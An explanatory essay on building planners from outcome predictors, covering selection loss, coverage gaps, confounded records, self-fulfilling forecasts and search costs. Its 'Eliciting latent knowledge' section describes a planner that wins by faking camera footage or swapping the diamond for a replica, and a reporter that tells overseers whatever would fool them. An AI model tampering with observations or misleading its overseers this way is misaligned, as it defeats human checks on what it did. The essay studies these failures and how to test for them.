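# When an accurate outcome predictor makes a capable planner, and when it does not

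## The parts of a planner built from a predictor

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, a planner is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal. A predictor is a system that predicts the outcome of a candidate plan in a given situation. Anyone with a predictor can build a planner that gathers candidate plans, runs the predictor on each, and carries out the one with the best predicted outcome. Control engineers were using a version of this method by the early 1960s. Chess programs also use it, as does much current robotics research, where the predictors are world models, neural networks that predict what will follow from a series of movements. The quality of the resulting planner depends partly on the predictor's accuracy, but researchers disagree about how much.

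### Three routes across town

It is eleven o'clock and a courier has to deliver a parcel by noon. The dispatcher thinks of three routes: the ring road, the town centre and the river road. A traffic model predicts that they will take 40, 45 and 50 minutes. The dispatcher scores each route by the minutes left before noon, which gives 20, 15 and 10, so the courier takes the ring road.

This small planner has four parts. The dispatcher is the generator, the source of candidate plans. The traffic model is the predictor. The scorer turns a predicted outcome into a number for how good it is, in this case by subtracting the travel time from sixty minutes. The search determines which candidates go to the predictor, in what order, and when to stop. Here it tries all three routes and keeps the one with the highest score, which is the simplest kind of search, called generate-and-rank.

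Other searches use the scores to decide which candidates to generate next. Many robot planners use the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of random action sequences, keeps the few that score best, draws the next batch near those, and repeats. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) examined two such planners, which by default run 30 rounds of 300 sequences, so each plan requires running the predictor on 9,000 candidates. A planner's search budget is the number of candidates it can evaluate before it must act.

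Researchers divide such a planner into slightly different parts. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, described a world model that predicts consequences, a separate task objective, and a search for actions that satisfy it. Rubi Hudson (2024), in *The Case for Predictive Models*, split a goal-directed system into modules for searching, predicting and evaluating, and pointed out that a person could search and evaluate while a machine only predicted. Neither separates the generator from the search, but a builder should, because proposing better options is a different improvement from examining more of them. A dispatcher who knows the town, for example, offers better routes without looking at more of them.

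The scorer should also be treated as a separate part, because it can be wrong when the predictor is right. Zhang and Li ran candidate plans in a simulator and applied the planner's own score to the real outcomes. They measured how far the top-scored plan fell short of the best one, on a scale where 0 is always choosing the best and 1 is choosing at random. In PointMaze, where a ball has to roll through a U-shaped maze, scoring real outcomes instead of predicted ones lowered one planner's shortfall from 0.61 to 0.06. In Push-T, where a round pusher has to line up a T-shaped block, the same change lowered it only from 0.58 to 0.53. Better prediction would have removed nearly all of the shortfall in PointMaze but little of it in Push-T, where the score itself was a poor measure of success.

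A planner is capable at a class of tasks if, within its search budget, it chooses plans that turn out in reality nearly as well as the best ones available. Where a task has a clear pass mark, a capable planner's plans usually pass. An agent is a planner that also carries out the plans it chooses. Holden Karnofsky, whom *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes at length, illustrated the difference with Google Maps, which he called a tool because it considers several routes, scores each and displays the best, but leaves the decision to the driver. If the program executed the best route instead of displaying it, the same calculation would control an agent. Turning a planner into an agent can therefore take very little code, and most of the difficulty lies in getting a capable planner.

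### What accuracy buys

Suppose the traffic model is never off by more than five minutes. How bad can the dispatcher's choice be?

Write V(a) for the true score of plan a, meaning the score of the outcome that would really follow, and P(a) for its predicted score. Assume that for every candidate in the pool the two differ by at most ε. Let c be the plan the planner chooses and b the candidate that is truly best. Then:

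- V(c) ≥ P(c) − ε, because the prediction for c is off by at most ε;
- P(c) ≥ P(b), because the planner chose c over b;
- P(b) ≥ V(b) − ε, because the prediction for b is off by at most ε.

Chaining the three lines gives V(c) ≥ V(b) − 2ε, so the chosen plan's value is within 2ε of that of the best candidate in the pool. The factor of two arises because the predictor can overestimate the chosen plan by up to ε while underestimating the best one by up to ε.

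The dispatcher overlooked an old bridge that was missing from the list. Crossing the bridge would have got the parcel there with 35 minutes to spare.

| Route | On the list | Predicted minutes to spare | True minutes to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | yes | 20 | 15 |
| Town centre | yes | 15 | 20 |
| River road | yes | 10 | 12 |
| Old bridge | no | none | 35 |

The courier takes the ring road and has 15 minutes left, which is 20 fewer than the bridge would have given. Five of those minutes come from ranking the ring road above the town centre. The other fifteen come from the bridge's absence. In general, with V* for the score of the best possible plan:

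V* − V(c) = [V* − V(b)] + [V(b) − V(c)] ≤ [V* − V(b)] + 2ε

The bracketed term V* − V(b) is the coverage gap, the difference in value between the best possible plan and the best candidate. The selection loss is what the planner loses by choosing badly within the pool, and it is at most 2ε. A more accurate predictor reduces the selection loss but not the coverage gap. Even with a predictor that is never wrong, the courier takes the route through the town centre and arrives fifteen minutes later than necessary.

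That statement holds for a fixed pool of candidates. In the cross-entropy method, the scores from one round determine where the next round's candidates fall, so a better predictor can also improve the pool, and a bad one can shift it toward useless candidates. Even then, accuracy helps only by guiding the search among candidates the generator can produce.

The bound is a worst case, and a builder can often get a tighter one from the predicted scores. If the chosen plan's predicted score beats a rival's by some margin, the rival can truly be better by at most 2ε minus that margin. The ring road's predicted lead over the town centre was five minutes, so the town centre could be better by at most 10 − 5 = 5 minutes. If the chosen plan leads every rival by more than 2ε, it is certainly the best candidate.

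Errors that affect every candidate equally don't change the planner's choice. If rain slows all three routes by eight minutes, every prediction is wrong but the ranking is the same. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, account for this in the bound. They shift all the predicted scores by a constant and rescale them by a positive factor to bring them as close as possible to the true scores, then measure the worst remaining error. The selection loss is at most twice that error, a bound that can be far smaller than 2ε. To see whether the difference matters in practice, they fixed pools of 128 candidates, ran every candidate in a simulator, and had models score the same pools before and after extra training. Prediction error fell in all 18 combinations of model, task and training recipe, but choices improved significantly in only 7. On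 a task with a robot and a cube, one recipe cut prediction error by 23% and changed 80% of the picks, of which 13% got better, 16% got worse and the rest tied. A model's overall prediction accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well a planner will perform, even on selection loss, which better accuracy is supposed to reduce.

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves an average-case bound. If the errors are random noise of typical size σ, independent of the candidates' true quality, the expected selection loss over N candidates is at most 2σ√(2 log N). This is about 6σ for a hundred candidates and 8.6σ for ten thousand, so a bigger pool narrows the coverage gap but slightly raises the bound on loss from noise. The proof requires a pool fixed without looking at the errors. A planner that searches on its own predictions violates this requirement, and a predictor that is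 accurate on average can be badly wrong on exactly the plans such a search finds.

All of this assumes that the scorer measures what the firm wants. If the old bridge charges a toll that the firm would rather not pay, minutes to spare was the wrong thing to score. Lu and colleagues count the loss from a wrong objective separately, and neither better prediction nor more candidates removes it.

### Coverage and selection

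Many tasks have a pass mark, and then the split takes a handier form. Call the probability that the pool contains at least one good plan its coverage. Then:

P(success) = coverage × P(the planner picks a good plan, given that the pool contains one)

A coverage failure occurs when none of the candidate plans is good. A selection failure occurs when the candidates include a good plan but the planner chooses one that isn't.

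Zhang and Li measured both factors by running every candidate from the last round of search. With a small search of 320 sequences, one planner had at least one successful candidate in 130 of 144 PointMaze episodes, or 90.3%. The top-scored candidate succeeded in 81 of those 130, about 62%, for an overall success rate of 56.2%. On Push-T, the top-scored candidate succeeded slightly more often when there was a successful candidate to choose, about 68% of the time. But only 26.4% of episodes had one, so the overall success rate was just 18.1%. Perfect selection from the same candidates would raise the success rate to 90.3% on PointMaze but only 26.4% on Push-T. When the Push-T planner used its standard search of 9,000 sequences, with the same predictor and scorer, the top-scored plan succeeded in 66.7% of episodes.

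These coverage figures count only the final round. A good plan discarded in an earlier round because of a low score counts as a coverage failure, even though bad ranking caused it. Coverage and ranking failures are therefore less separate in an iterative search than the product suggests.

*Action from Adjacent Set in Physical Space Outperforms the Best Prediction* (2026) uses the same arithmetic. It writes success as the chance that the pool holds a feasible plan times the chance that a feasible plan stays among the top few after scoring. Every pool in its test held a feasible plan, so the failures caused by infeasible plans with better scores were purely selection failures. For language models, *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) bounds the error of a system that samples k answers and judges them. More samples reduce the misses that come from bad luck in sampling,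 and more judging reduces selection error. The remaining error comes from the generator's blind spot, the set of problems it never answers correctly however many samples are drawn, and no predictor or judge can correct it.

### Two opposed intuitions

Hudson holds that a predictive model is easy to turn into an agent, because it needs only "some scaffolding that lets the model generate actions and evaluate outcomes". On this view, prediction is the hard part of intelligence, and someone with a good enough predictor needs to add only routine search.

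A set of personal notes titled *predictive AI* restates Hudson's argument as a loop (go over the actions, predict how good each would be, take the best) and then raises a possible problem with it, that the space of actions may be large and good ones hard to find, though easy to evaluate. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictionalised dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, develops this problem further. The Wentworth in the dialogue imagines asking a machine for a plan to cure cancer. The space of plans is exponentially large, most plans do not work, and "the hard part lives in the choosing of the plans". He worries mainly about safety, because he expects most of the plans that work to be hostile to human values, but the point about search does not depend on that worry. On this view, most of the difficulty is in finding candidates, and a predictor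 only checks what something else has found.

The first reader to comment on the dialogue replied that the argument has the same structure if one replaces curing cancer with beating a chess grandmaster, where it clearly fails, so its success must depend on the particular task. That seems right, and the relevant feature of the task is the size of the coverage gap in the inequality above. Both intuitions are guesses about that size. The gap is small when a generator that takes little compute reaches a near-best plan within the budget, as a road map does for most deliveries, and it can be enormous when good plans are rare.

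Experiments that give a planner an exact predictor test directly how much prediction accuracy matters, and they have had mixed results so far. In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced a learned predictor with the simulator's true dynamics, without changing the scorer or search budget. Success rose from 66.2% to 76.8% on a cube-moving task but fell slightly, from 87.7% to 85.5%, on a two-room navigation task. In 127 of the 139 cube episodes that still failed, the search had no candidate that reached the goal either time it planned. When the planner kept the learned predictor and was given guidance, learned from demonstrations, about which actions to try, success on the cube task reached 94.7%.

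*pico-WAM* (2026) found the reverse in a different planner. Scoring the learned policy's proposals exactly raised the task score by 12.2 points, while generating the proposals from exact simulator states brought no detectable gain. The second result is weaker than it sounds, because the same learned policy still made the proposals and only the states it worked from became exact. The first result still shows that the planner's generator was already producing better plans than the planner chose.

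*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that adding search can make performance worse even when the model is highly accurate, which suggests that search is not a routine part of building a planner.

### The order of work

Someone building a planner, or judging whether a predictor could become one, should start with the decisive questions that take little effort to answer.

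1. Check what the predictor answers. It has to accept a plan as input and return an outcome that a scorer can use, and if it does not, nothing further down the list matters.
2. Estimate how many candidates it would take to include a good one, and compare that number with the search budget.
3. Choose the units of action, the source of candidates and the search method, including how far ahead to plan and how often to replan.
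4. Guard against ranking errors, especially plans that score well because the predictor is wrong about them.
5. Run the planner on tasks with known good plans and find out which part limits it before paying to improve any of them.

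## Checking that the predictor answers the right question

A planner needs to know what would happen if someone carried out a given plan. Most predictors learn from records of what happened when other people acted for their own reasons. The two can differ widely even when the predictor fits its records perfectly, so a builder should check for the difference before working on search.

### What happened when other people did it

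Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half with a severe form of a disease and half with a mild form. Its doctors gave a drug mostly to the severe cases.

| | Treated | Of whom survived | Untreated | Of whom survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 95 (95%) | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| All | 500 | 295 (59%) | 500 | 390 (78%) |

The drug helps both groups, yet treated patients died more often than untreated ones. A predictor whose only input is whether a patient got the drug will forecast 59% survival with it and 78% without. Both forecasts will be exactly right as long as the same doctors keep choosing who gets the drug. A planner that relied on these forecasts would withhold the drug from everyone, and 60% of patients would survive, compared with 72.5% if everyone received it.

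Statisticians write do(treat) for a treatment that someone imposes from outside, as opposed to one that merely appears in the records:

- P(survive | treat) = 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 95% = 59%
- P(survive | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 95% = 72.5%

Both lines use the same survival rates and differ only in their weights. Severe cases make up 80% of the patients whom doctors chose to treat but only half of all patients. Severity is a confounder, a factor that influences both the action and the outcome. More records from the same doctors would only make the 59% estimate more precise.

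*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) gives conditions under which the two quantities are equal. The main conditions are that the choice of action gives no information about the case beyond the predictor's inputs, and that the records include every candidate action in every situation where the planner might consider it. If either fails, two worlds can produce identical records and still differ in what an action would do. *WhatIf* (2026) points out that missing information confounds the records only if it also influenced the choice of action. If the doctors had chosen treatments by coin toss, a predictor without data on severity would have forecast 72.5% and 60%, which would be imprecise for any one patient but would still give the drug's effect correctly.

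Driving records fail the second condition. Human drivers brake or swerve when they see danger, so the logs hold almost no examples of what happens when they don't. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) gave two published world models, Vista and GEM, the view from a car half a second before a real crash and the path the car actually took. Vista and GEM predicted a collision in 9% and 12% of 100 scenes, compared with 86% for a model also trained on accident videos. The predicted video often showed the car slowing or stopping instead of following the given path, so the model had evaluated a safer plan than the one it was given. In tests with a van and a pedestrian dummy, a planner using Vista chose correctly every time before the dummy began to cross, but only 30% of the time once the dummy was in the van's path.

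A predictor can ignore the plan and still look accurate. Consecutive video frames are so similar that a model that returns the current frame has a low error, but it gives every plan the same score. In *AD-WM*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a robot's predictor to predict the change in the scene, in a form from which a second network could recover the action. With the same planner, the success rate at moving a cube from hard starting positions rose from 3.7% to 52.0%.

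### When a model takes its own actions as evidence

Confounding takes a different form when the predictor also supplies the actions, as a language model does when it writes text. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a record from the items before it, learns from records of many of these games. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

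When the model plays, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, when the true chance is one half. In the records, opening box 1 was evidence that the prize was there because the expert knew where it was, but the model's calculation treats its own random pick as the same evidence. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. A planner that ran this predictor on both boxes would get a prediction of a certain prize for each, so it would assign no value to a hint about where the prize was.

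The repair is the same change of weights as in the hospital. With θ for the prize's location:

- P(prize | open 1) = Σ P(prize | θ, open 1) × P(θ | open 1) = 1
- P(prize | do(open 1)) = Σ P(prize | θ, open 1) × P(θ) = ½

In the second line, the model's own action is an intervention, so it can change the model's predictions about what happens next but not the probabilities it assigns to where the prize already was. Later observations still count as evidence in the usual way.

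The delusion can reinforce itself over many rounds. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambler facing five slot machines. One machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitator plays machine 3 and loses. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by three. But if the imitator counts its own choice as an expert's, that choice multiplies the same odds by six, so they double after a loss. The deluded imitator settled on a wrong machine in two of three twenty-round runs. When it treated its own choices as interventions, it came to favour the best machine in all three.

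This correction requires some model of the hidden cause, which a network trained on raw records doesn't have. Ortega and colleagues showed that a network can learn one if it chooses its own actions during training and, at each step, an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what they would have done. Recordings alone are generally not enough, even if they contain every possible sequence of events. The problem disappears when the observations reveal what the expert knew, as they would if the boxes were made of glass.

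Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that a model can also unlearn delusions by training on the results of its own actions. Their model first learned from experts who opened padlocks knowing the whole code, part of which changed from game to game. Training it on its own attempts, with failed attempts labelled as failures, reduced a measure of its delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. It still opened the lock roughly one time in six, but its forecasts of success were far more realistic.

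They also describe a related fault that affects any planner that scores a first move on its own. In a three-round card game, playing card A every time always wins, starting with card B wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, those who start with A win only a quarter of the time, because most of them play a different card later. A predictor trained on their games therefore rates B as the better opening, which is correct for those players but not for a planner that would follow A with two more As. Asking the predictor about the complete plan avoids the error, since A, A, A always wins in the recorded games.

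### What the prediction leaves out

A predictor can be right about every intervention and still omit the outcome the planner is meant to achieve. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, gives the standard example. It describes the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The controls are too complicated for the owner, so a planner operates them. The predictor takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate some of these predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the planner searches for the action sequence whose predicted video the model rates highest.

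Some plans stop the thief, while others let the thief take the diamond and leave a fake on the pedestal, or put a false picture in front of the camera. The predicted footage is correct and shows what looks like a diamond in every case, so the ratings cannot separate the good plans from the bad. In terms of the 2ε bound, the error in the footage is zero, but the error in the score can be as large as the value of the diamond.

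Search can make this worse. A commenter on ARC's announcement of the report noted that controlling the observation can be easier than controlling the rest of the world. If faking the picture takes fewer or simpler steps than stopping a skilled thief, a search is likely to find the fake first.

Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install more cameras, but expect that a strong enough planner could find action sequences that fool them all. They would rather train a second output of the predictor, called a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. This could work because the predictor must in some form represent the tampering in order to forecast what a doctored camera will show. However, people can supply correct answers only for simple cases that they fully understand, and two different reporters would give all of those answers correctly. One translates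 what the predictor represents, while the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe, and so reports that the diamond is safe whenever the footage would fool a person. The training data does not favour the first over the second. A later reviewer on the announcement page described the problem as still open.

The same problem arises in more ordinary cases that involve no thief. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that a robot's model can predict plausible images and still miss a hidden variable that decides the outcome, such as the position of an object out of view or how two objects are touching. A builder can often fix this by adding a sensor or predicting the variable directly. The SmartVault is harder because the plan itself can interfere with the measurement.

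### Predictions that change what they predict

If the dispatcher's traffic model sent its forecasts to every driver in town, a forecast of a clear ring road would draw enough traffic there to make the forecast wrong. Other forecasts cause the outcomes they predict, and these are more dangerous because they still look accurate.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients, because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from the growth rate of the tumour, and reserves treatment for the patients with the best forecasts, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The centre now withholds treatment from the patients whom it would have helped, they die sooner,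 and the model separates long survivors from short ones even better than before. Nobody checking its accuracy would see a problem. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analysed, a model whose probabilities were correct both before and after deployment was useless for decisions, because it could stay correct only by changing nothing.

Someone might instead ask for a forecast that accounts for its own effect. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) shows why this request often has no single answer. Suppose a founder asks an oracle, a system that only answers questions, how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will also read the answer. Announcing 0.1 would scare them off and make 0.1 correct, announcing 0.9 would attract enough money to make 0.9 correct, and 0.8 would also be correct if announced. An oracle that picks one of the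 three is deciding the company's future on some basis other than the question. This matters for proposals to make AI safe by having it only predict, because a system that can choose among self-fulfilling answers can steer events.

Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer gives a single probability, 0.4 in Heitzig's example, but that number no longer applies once the founder reads it. Announcing 0.4 lowers the true chance to about 0.31, announcing 0.31 lowers it to 0.23, and repeated corrections approach 0.1. Heitzig proposes reporting the smallest set of probabilities that stays correct however its readers narrow it down. If announcing a higher probability never lowers the true chance, and announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside the range of reactions to its members, the smallest such interval runs from the point where the corrections settle to the no-information answer,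 here from 0.1 to 0.4. This rule determines what the oracle reports, but applying it requires an estimate of how people would react to answers that nobody has ever announced. Heitzig lists how to get that estimate as an open question.

A planner can avoid much of this difficulty by treating the announcement as part of the plan. The predictor can then predict the outcome of "tell the investors 0.9, then launch" as it would for any other action. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) similarly treats a published prediction as an intervention that can alter the future but not the past, so only the person or system choosing what to publish faces the problem of several consistent answers.

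### Tests to run before building the planner

Choosing some actions at random and comparing the forecasts with the results can reveal confounding or delusion. The hospital's predictor implies that the drug lowers survival by 19 points, but the drug raises it by 12.5. A trial that gave the drug to a random 50 of 100 patients would measure the effect with a standard error of about nine points, small enough to expose an error of more than 30 points. Yu constructed a set of two-action problems in which no number of records alone is enough to guarantee the right choice, but one informative trial is.

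The test is easier to run in a simulator. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) save the simulator's complete state and run it forward twice, once with the action in question and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. Everything else is identical, so any difference between the two futures is the effect of the action, and the predictor should forecast that difference. Qiu and colleagues ran a set of candidate plans from the same starting state and compared their predicted and real costs. How well a model ranked the full set did not track how well its planner performed. The true quality of the plans it scored highest came closer to tracking performance, so the comparison should concentrate on those plans.

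One can test for missing information by staging pairs of outcomes that differ in what the goal depends on but produce sensor readings that are as similar as possible. In the SmartVault, the owner could replace the diamond with a replica, or loop old footage into the camera, and then run the predictor on the actions that produced the trick. If the score doesn't drop, the planner cannot distinguish success from a convincing fake. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the owner can stage only the tricks that people have thought of.

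*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes testing whether predictions alter outcomes by issuing some of them at random. Comparing outcomes after high and low forecasts is not enough, because the forecasts already follow real differences between cases, and patients with poor forecasts would die sooner even if nobody read them. Random forecasts don't depend on the case, so if outcomes differ with what people were told, the predictor has to take the announced forecast as an input. Where a false forecast could hurt someone, a builder can instead withhold the real one from a random group, which at least shows whether reading it makes a difference.

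## Estimating how many candidate plans must be tried

Once the predictor has passed these tests, the builder can estimate how many candidates it would take to include a good plan. The builder may then have to abandon the project, because some tasks would require checking an impractical number of plans even with an instant predictor that is never wrong.

### Blind search

Suppose the generator draws candidates independently, and each one is good enough with probability p. All n of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

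coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each candidate plan independently has probability p of being good, finding the first good one takes 1/p draws on average. When p is small, however, 1/p draws have only about a 63% chance of including a good one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3/p draws, and raising it to 99% takes about 4.6/p.

To measure p, one can run the generator on sample tasks and count the good plans. If 300 draws on a task produce none, p is probably below 1%, since a generator with p of 1% or more would produce at least one good plan in 300 draws at least 95% of the time. Averaging p over tasks where it differs, before using the formula, overstates the chance of finding a good plan. If p is 2% on half the tasks and zero on the rest, the average is 1%, and the formula gives a 99% chance of finding a good plan in 500 draws. The true figure is 50%, and more draws will not raise it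 because the generator never produces a good plan on half the tasks.

Without a generator to test, one can estimate p by counting plans. With b choices at each of H steps there are b^H plans, and if k of them are good, a generator that picks uniformly picks a good one with probability p = k / b^H. A courier who can leave each of 20 junctions in three directions has 3^20 routes, or about 3.5 billion. Making the predictor a thousand times faster extends an exhaustive search by only six steps when there are three choices per step, and by only three steps when there are ten.

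Suppose a perfect simulator of a six-digit combination lock immediately predicts whether any given code would open it. There are a million codes, so finding the right one takes about 500,000 tries on average if they are tried in order, or a million if they are guessed at random without keeping track of earlier guesses. Making the simulator more accurate can't reduce either number, because it is already never wrong.

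Hash functions give a larger example. A hash function turns any input, such as an email, into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random but is always the same for the same input. Suppose the goal is to find an input whose hash starts with 40 zero bits. Each input has a 1 in 2^40 chance, so the search takes about 10^12 tries, or 30 hours at ten million hashes a second. Every further zero doubles the time, and 80 zeros would take nearly four billion years at the same speed. In 1997 Adam Back proposed a defence against spam based on this kind of search. Anyone sending an email would first have to find an input whose hash starts with a certain number of zeros. This would take little computing time for one message, but the time would add up for a spammer sending millions. The recipient could check the result by computing a single hash.

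### Slow returns on extra samples

Many tasks have no pass mark, only better and worse plans. Suppose that the quality of the generator's candidates follows a normal distribution. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected best of n draws, in standard deviations above the mean:

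(0.2069 × ln ln n + 0.942)^4

The last column of the table applies it to a courier whose candidate routes take 60 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of five minutes.

| Candidates | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected fastest route, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 52 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 41 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 36 |

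The first hundred candidates save about 12 minutes, and the next 999,900 save about 12 more. A generator whose average route was 12 minutes faster, with the same spread, would match the million-candidate result with a hundred draws. Finding a plan six standard deviations above the mean takes about a billion draws on average, and finding one at eight takes about 1.6 × 10^15. Real distributions are rarely exactly normal this far out. Extra sampling helps more if the upper tail is longer, and less if there is a hard limit, such as the time a courier would take in a straight line at top speed.

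The slow return also shows in how far best-of-n sampling, which draws n plans and keeps the best, shifts the probabilities of plans from those of the original generator. It can make no plan more than n times as probable as before, because the plan has to be among the n draws. The usual measure of the overall shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the plans that best-of-n sampling produces, measured in nats. It is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for a hundred draws and 12.8 for a million.

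To derive the formula, let u be a plan's rank, scaled from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so that u is uniform for a single draw. For the best of n draws, u has density n·u^(n−1), and ln u averages −1/n. The divergence is therefore the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)), which equals ln n − (n − 1)/n.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many earlier papers gave it as exact. The paper's counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The best of n draws is bad with probability 1/2^n, and the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, whereas the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so unlikely that the n draws almost never repeat, as with long texts.

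Beirami and colleagues also proved that the best of n samples beats a single fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time. A 99% win rate is therefore a modest result that takes only about a hundred samples.

The divergence also limits how much quality can improve. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) relates the two through inequalities that depend on the tails of the score distribution. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, a divergence of D nats can raise the average score by at most σ√(2D). This limit is 2.7 standard deviations for a hundred draws and 5.1 for a million, only slightly above the 2.5 and 4.9 in the table. No other change to the generator with the same divergence could do much better, so a cleverer selection rule would not fix generate-and-rank's slow improvement.

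### Continuous actions

Robot planners usually choose real numbers, such as the speed of each joint, so they have no finite list of plans to count. Gao and colleagues proved a bound for this case. Describe a plan by m numbers between 0 and 1, and suppose that it succeeds if it lies within distance ε of a hidden target, which is equally likely to be anywhere. The planner can put n plans to an exact predictor, choosing each one in the light of earlier answers, and then make one final guess. The predictor answers only yes or no. Then:

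P(success) ≤ (n + 1) × c_m × ε^m

Here c_m is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions. The proof takes four steps:

- Fix the planner's random choices in advance, so that each query depends only on the answers so far.
- Until a query hits the target region, every answer is no. The planner therefore works through a fixed list of n queries and a fixed final guess, and can depart from the list only after a hit.
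- It follows that the planner can succeed only if the target lies within ε of one of those n + 1 points.
- The region within ε of one point has a volume of at most c_m × ε^m, so the n + 1 regions fill at most (n + 1) × c_m × ε^m of a cube whose volume is 1. Since the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the cube, this is also an upper limit on the chance of success. Averaging over the planner's random choices does not change it.

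A two-step plan for an arm with five joints has m = 10, and the volume c_10 is π^5/120, or about 2.55. With ε = 0.1 and 9,000 queries, the budget of the cross-entropy planners described earlier, the chance of success is at most 9,001 × 2.55 × 10^−10, or about two in a million. A 50% chance would take nearly two billion queries. In two dimensions with the same tolerance, each query covers 3% of the square, so 9,000 queries are far more than the planner needs.

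The formula does not include the predictor's quality, but it depends heavily on three assumptions, and most real planners can break at least one of them.

The easiest assumption to relax is that the predictor gives only yes-or-no feedback. If it returned the distance to the target instead, eleven queries in general position would determine a ten-dimensional target exactly, just as a phone's position can be calculated from its distances to several satellites. Few scores are that informative, but the cross-entropy method can home in on the target using a score that simply improves as the plan gets closer. A graded score does not guarantee success, since the searches that failed on Gao and colleagues' cube task also had one.

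The planner also usually has some information about the target. If it has a recording of someone doing a similar task, and the recorded action lies within ε of the target, adding that action to the pool guarantees success in Gao and colleagues' setting. The difficulty is then finding the right recording, and on one of their tasks, starting from recordings made the planner perform worse.

The remaining assumption is black-box access, meaning the planner can learn about the predictor only by giving it plans and seeing what it predicts. A planner that could read the predictor's formula might find the target there without testing any plans.

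A smooth score helps much less if the planner chooses all its candidates in advance. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) assumes that a plan's value falls by at most a fixed amount for each unit of distance from the best plan. If N candidates form an even grid over a d-dimensional region, the coverage gap then shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving the gap takes four times as many candidates in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. With 9,000 candidates, N^(−1/d) is about 0.01 in two dimensions and 0.4 in ten, so the ten-dimensional grid is still very coarse.

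For this reason, Zhang and colleagues' planner searches over a few numbers that describe where the robot's hand should go, and a separate controller works out the joint movements. The planner tries five positions at a time, around one that a vision-language model suggests, and relies on replanning for finer adjustments. The N^(−1/d) rate applies to dense grids and random sampling, not to this five-point search.

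### Long plans in an uncertain world

When an action can have several results, the planner has to consider what it would do after each of them. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, studied planners that have only a simulator. Given a situation and an action, the simulator returns a reward and one randomly drawn next situation. Their algorithm chooses a single action as follows:

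1. From the current situation, simulate each of the k available actions C times, which gives kC next situations.
2. Do the same from each of those, and continue to a depth of H steps. Give the situations at the bottom a value of zero.
3. Work back up. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the average value of the C situations that followed it, reduced by a discount because later rewards count for less. A situation is worth as much as its best action.
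4. Carry out the action that is worth most at the top.

This takes on the order of (kC)^H simulator calls. Kearns and colleagues proved that, for suitable C and H, the resulting behaviour is nearly optimal however many situations the world contains, even infinitely many. This improved on earlier methods, which slowed down in proportion to the number of situations, but the guarantee requires an impractical number of calls. With two actions, a discount of 0.9 per step and a tolerated loss of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, the paper's formulas require a depth (H) of 79 and about 55 billion samples (C) of each action at every point, for a total of more than 10^870 calls. A practical planner has to use a far smaller tree and do without the guarantee.

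They also proved that no planner with only a simulator can avoid exponential growth in every case. One example is a tree of two-way choices H levels deep, with a reward at one randomly chosen leaf. Every simulator call returns zero until the planner reaches that leaf, so finding it takes on the order of 2^H calls. With 40 levels, this search is as long as the one for 40 zero bits, even though each choice in the tree has a fixed outcome.

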